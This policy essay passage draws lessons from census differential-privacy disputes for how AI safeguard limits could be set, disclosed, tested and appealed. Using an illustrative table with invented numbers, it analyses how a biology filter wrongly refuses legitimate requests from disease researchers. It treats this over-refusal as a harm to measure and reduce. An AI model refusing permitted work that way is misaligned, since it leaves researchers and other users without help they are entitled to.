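*Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), an explainer by the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that takes no position on the ban, distinguishes two kinds of decision. Accountable officials should decide how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable, how much detail to give up to reduce it, and who bears the risk. Statisticians should then find the method that meets those requirements with the least loss.

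Technical and policy decisions are sometimes hard to separate. Career officials divided the privacy budget, but this was a policy decision as well as a technical one, because it determined whether blocks or tribal areas got more accurate figures.

The 2026 order has the opposite fault. It names forbidden techniques, so the Data Foundation is generous in reading it as a legitimate policy judgment about how far published figures may depart from the data. Instead of banning techniques, the Department could have set a maximum error and a maximum risk for each kind of table and let staff choose the method. The Data Foundation also notes that Congress had already told the White House budget office to set standards for rating the sensitivity of data products, with public risk assessments. The office had not issued the standards by July 2026.

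An AI developer could separate the decisions by having its engineers prepare a list of options. The table shows such a list, with invented numbers, for a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions.

| Filter setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused, general public | Legitimate requests refused, disease researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.02% | 5% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 30% |
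| Strict | 99% | 1% | 70% |

Engineers can fill in the table, but engineering expertise is not enough to choose a row. A named executive or regulator should make that choice and publish the reasons. The table should also include the option of not using the safeguard. Northwestern IPR's *Differential Privacy (DP) for Policy* (2025) similarly advises agencies to check that differential privacy suits the setting before assuming it is the ethical choice.

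### The old errors and outside tests

Before it proposed a replacement for swapping, the Bureau could have published a summary of swapping's errors, such as the average error in counts by race for areas of different sizes. An attacker could have learned little about any household from broad averages, and the Bureau could have added noise to them. Users could then have compared the two methods before the Bureau chose between them.

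Before adding a safeguard, a developer would have to measure its existing service in the same way and keep the results as a fixed baseline for later versions. For a medical assistant, the comparison should also include whatever patients would otherwise use, which for some speakers of a small language may be no medical advice.

Outsiders should then repeat the measurements. They would need access to the system with and without the safeguard, and a set of legitimate requests written by the people the safeguard is most likely to refuse. This test requires far fewer trials than the thousands needed to show that dangerous failures are rare. If a filter refuses 30 percent of researchers' legitimate requests, a random sample of 400 requests is enough to estimate that rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

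Calls for outside testing of AI mostly concern danger. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined consumer and AI safety groups in asking Senate leaders to require independent audits of advanced models (ARI, 2026). Such audits are necessary, but an auditor who looked only for dangerous answers would give a perfect score to a system that refused every request.

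### Registries and labels

Comparing organisations' settings could show whether one has made an unusual choice. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, report 2016 interviews with 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy. One organisation had a total ε of 0.1, and another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 a year. Some had run simulations to find a value that kept the results useful, and others had started from an earlier system's value. One interviewee called the organisation's settings "an arbitrary choice". Only those who began by working out how an attack might succeed had put privacy ahead of usefulness.

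The researchers proposed a public Epsilon Registry, in which every organisation would have to disclose:

- how information about one person could reach someone else
- whether the guarantee covers a single event or a person's whole history
- the ε for each protected item
- how quickly privacy loss builds up
- when the organisation stops using the data
- which variant of differential privacy it uses
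- why it made these choices

The value of ε alone can be misleading. A company that allows an ε of 1 per day might advertise only the daily figure, but by simple composition the limit for someone whose data it uses every day is 365 after a year. Large values are also hard to compare. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, publishing the exact number of people in a database who floss has an infinite ε, and so does publishing everyone's name and flossing habits, although the second exposes far more.

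Advocates of disclosure wanted a law to require it because companies had little reason to volunteer it, but the registry that followed is voluntary. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run the registry. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which banned differential privacy at two of its other agencies less than nine months later. A working version of the registry is already online. OpenDP, the open-source project behind it, says there are still few guidelines for choosing settings.

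*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a study in which 16 practitioners tried a prototype registry containing 21 real systems. Several thought it would help them choose settings or persuade their legal teams. Two warned that people might copy popular but poor choices. The lowest of the registry's three disclosure levels does not require ε, so a company could appear in it without revealing how strong its guarantee is. The registry also has no separate field for how much accuracy different groups lose. The Bureau could have completed every field for the 2020 census without telling a county planner the likely error in a count.

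A label could include that information. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experts what a label should contain. The experts agreed on the importance of ε and of stating who or what the guarantee covers, but not on what counts as a good value for ε. Their suggestions ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five favoured 4 or less, and one said that anything above 10 was "basically no privacy".

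The experts also disagreed about whether the public needs information on accuracy. One feared that organisations would use it to talk people into accepting weaker privacy. Another thought that people in very small groups might not answer a survey if the label showed that their group's figures would be useless. Losing their responses would harm the survey, but those people would have good reason to want the information.

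Ten of the experts supported a label with a simple summary on top and technical details underneath. Two wanted a middle layer for people such as demographers, who need more detail than the general public. Most of the census's critics belonged to that group. Dibia and colleagues have not yet tested their label on data users.

Official guidance can help people interpret such disclosures. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice on judging claims about the method. When NIST sought comments on the draft, its slides listed the larger effect of noise on small groups as a hazard. But the guidelines do not prescribe a setting. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, told NIST that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

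A comparable label for an AI safeguard would show which failures the limit covers and whether that limit applies per request, per user or per year. It would also give the rate of wrongful refusals for each affected group.

### Error targets for named groups

Error targets let a group request a specific level of accuracy and show others how much privacy loss, measured by ε, it would require. Under the plain Laplace method, 95 percent of published counts fall within ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε, of the truth. If tribal governments need total populations to be within five people of the truth that often, those counts require an ε of about 0.6. The same 0.6 covers all reservations that have no residents in common. Adding separate tables by sex and by age group with the same accuracy would raise the total to 1.8. The Bureau's real system would require different values of ε, which the Bureau could estimate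 by simulation.

A target can also be a compromise between ordinary noise and an exemption. When the Bureau refused to keep state-level figures for tribal areas exact, it could have promised to keep the error below a stated size. Tribes could then have planned around that limit, and the resulting loss of privacy would have been known.

Targets protect only the groups they name, so an AI regulator would have to consult widely before testing began. It would also have to set a minimum standard for each group and specify what happens when there is too little evidence. In the medical assistant example, the regulator could let speakers of the minority language use the assistant, with a nurse checking its answers, while the company collected the remaining 2,000 tests. A deadline would keep the company from leaving these speakers with the slower service indefinitely.

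### Appeals and reviews

Census users saw demonstration data with the final settings too late to influence those settings. For an appeal to be useful, the Bureau would have had to settle on a proposal several months earlier and publish the demonstration data with it. Users could then have had a month to object, and an independent panel could have answered in writing before the Bureau made the tables.

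The panel would have had to decide the appeals together. If 20 users were each granted an extra 0.5 of ε for counts that include the same people, the total ε would rise by 10. A panel that decided the appeals one at a time might approve each as reasonable and end up with a guarantee so weak that nobody would have chosen it.

AI users would need two kinds of appeal. Someone whose legitimate request was refused needs a person to decide the appeal quickly. A profession whose requests are often refused needs someone to examine the refusal rate and, if necessary, change the filter.

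Later reviews can correct some mistakes that an appeal misses. An agency can publish more accurate figures later, but it cannot take back information it has already revealed. This favours starting with a strict privacy setting and relaxing it later, except where users must act on the first release, as states do when they draw districts. Similarly, a developer can change a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

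Technical advances should also prompt reviews. BlueDown, for example, reduced the error in county-level race counts by about a fifth under the same privacy guarantee. AI changes so quickly that a regulator might need to review its limits every few months. A limit on severe harm should stay in force until the regulator decides otherwise, because letting it expire automatically would reward anyone who could delay the review.

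### Who would set and contest AI limits

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who sets the limits | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
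| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government sets safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations |

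The SAFE AI Act would also let a government centre require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

These powers mainly concern relations between the government and developers. The only remedy for outsiders that Hashim and colleagues describe is in the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help someone whom a model had harmed, but it would do little for a researcher whose work a filter blocks, or for people who cannot use an assistant because nobody has tested it in their language.

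States could fill some of these gaps. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version and the other two bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, but this right may not help someone who objects to a lawful safeguard because of the burden it puts on them.

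### Vetted access to Mythos

Safeguards that are not formal guarantees can also burden some users more than others. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes two versions of one underlying model. Neither has a proven limit on how often someone could misuse it. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

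The filter in the earlier table shows why a developer might offer such an exception. Suppose disease researchers make 20,000 of a million legitimate requests. At the medium setting, the filter refuses 6,000 of their requests and 980 of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is only 0.7 percent, but 86 percent of the refusals fall on the researchers. If vetted access removed the filter for four fifths of the researchers' requests, the number refused would drop to 1,200. The remaining refusals might fall mostly on small laboratories and people working alone, who may find it hardest to apply, just as small rural governments struggle to use the secure centres for census data.

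Exceptions also weaken the protection. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an outsider misuse its access. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 10 percent a year with 20 organisations and 63 percent with 200. The developer can reduce the risk by monitoring use, but it has to count the exceptions when it states how strong the safeguard is. The Bureau's published ε did not count the privacy lost through invariants.

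To let outsiders judge whether a system of vetted access is fair, a developer would have to publish approval rates and waiting times for different kinds of applicant. It would also have to give rejected applicants a reason and a second reviewer.

### Capture and disclosure

Organised groups can dominate any consultation, as data users did in the census. With AI, developers are likely to have the most influence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers put the company's business interests ahead of safety and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release. A regulator could commission surveys and pay for experts to represent people who would not otherwise be heard. It could also publish every request for a change and how it responded.

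Openness can also help opponents, as it helped the Bureau's critics. Practitioners told Nanayakkara and colleagues that regulators or critics might use a registry entry against the organisation that supplied it. One remedy is to require the same disclosure from everyone, so that no organisation is at a disadvantage for being open. A regulator could also give organisations time to correct honest mistakes before penalising them.

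Some details of AI safeguards should stay secret because a filter, unlike differential privacy, may fail once someone knows exactly how it works. A developer can still publish refusal rates for each group without publishing the filter's rules, and let independent testers check those rates in private.

### Where AI differs from the census

The Bureau is legally required to count everyone and keep their answers confidential, and people who use its data have no other census. They can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, as Justin Phillips did for the noisy counts, but the Act does not cover a private developer's files. A developer can usually choose whom to serve and may respond to complaints by withdrawing a product. Its users may then switch to a rival with weaker safeguards. Procedures that the Bureau could have adopted by itself may therefore require legislation when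 applied to AI companies.

Noise and refusals also affect people differently. A town planner can still use a count that is off by five, but a refused request gives a researcher nothing, and the filter will probably refuse similar requests again. The researcher does know about the refusal, though, and can complain. If a safeguard instead makes an answer worse without the user knowing, the user may rely on that answer. Developers should therefore tell users when a safeguard has changed or shortened an answer.

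The possible harm may also reach many more people than in the census. A census table that reveals Bob's race mainly harms him, but someone who uses an AI model to make a dangerous virus could kill people who have never used the model. This is a strong reason to keep a restriction in place while an appeal is pending, even if the applicant is probably honest. Because the delay burdens the applicant, the reviewer should have a deadline. If the reviewer misses it, a more senior official should have to decide the case, since automatic approval could let a dangerous request through.
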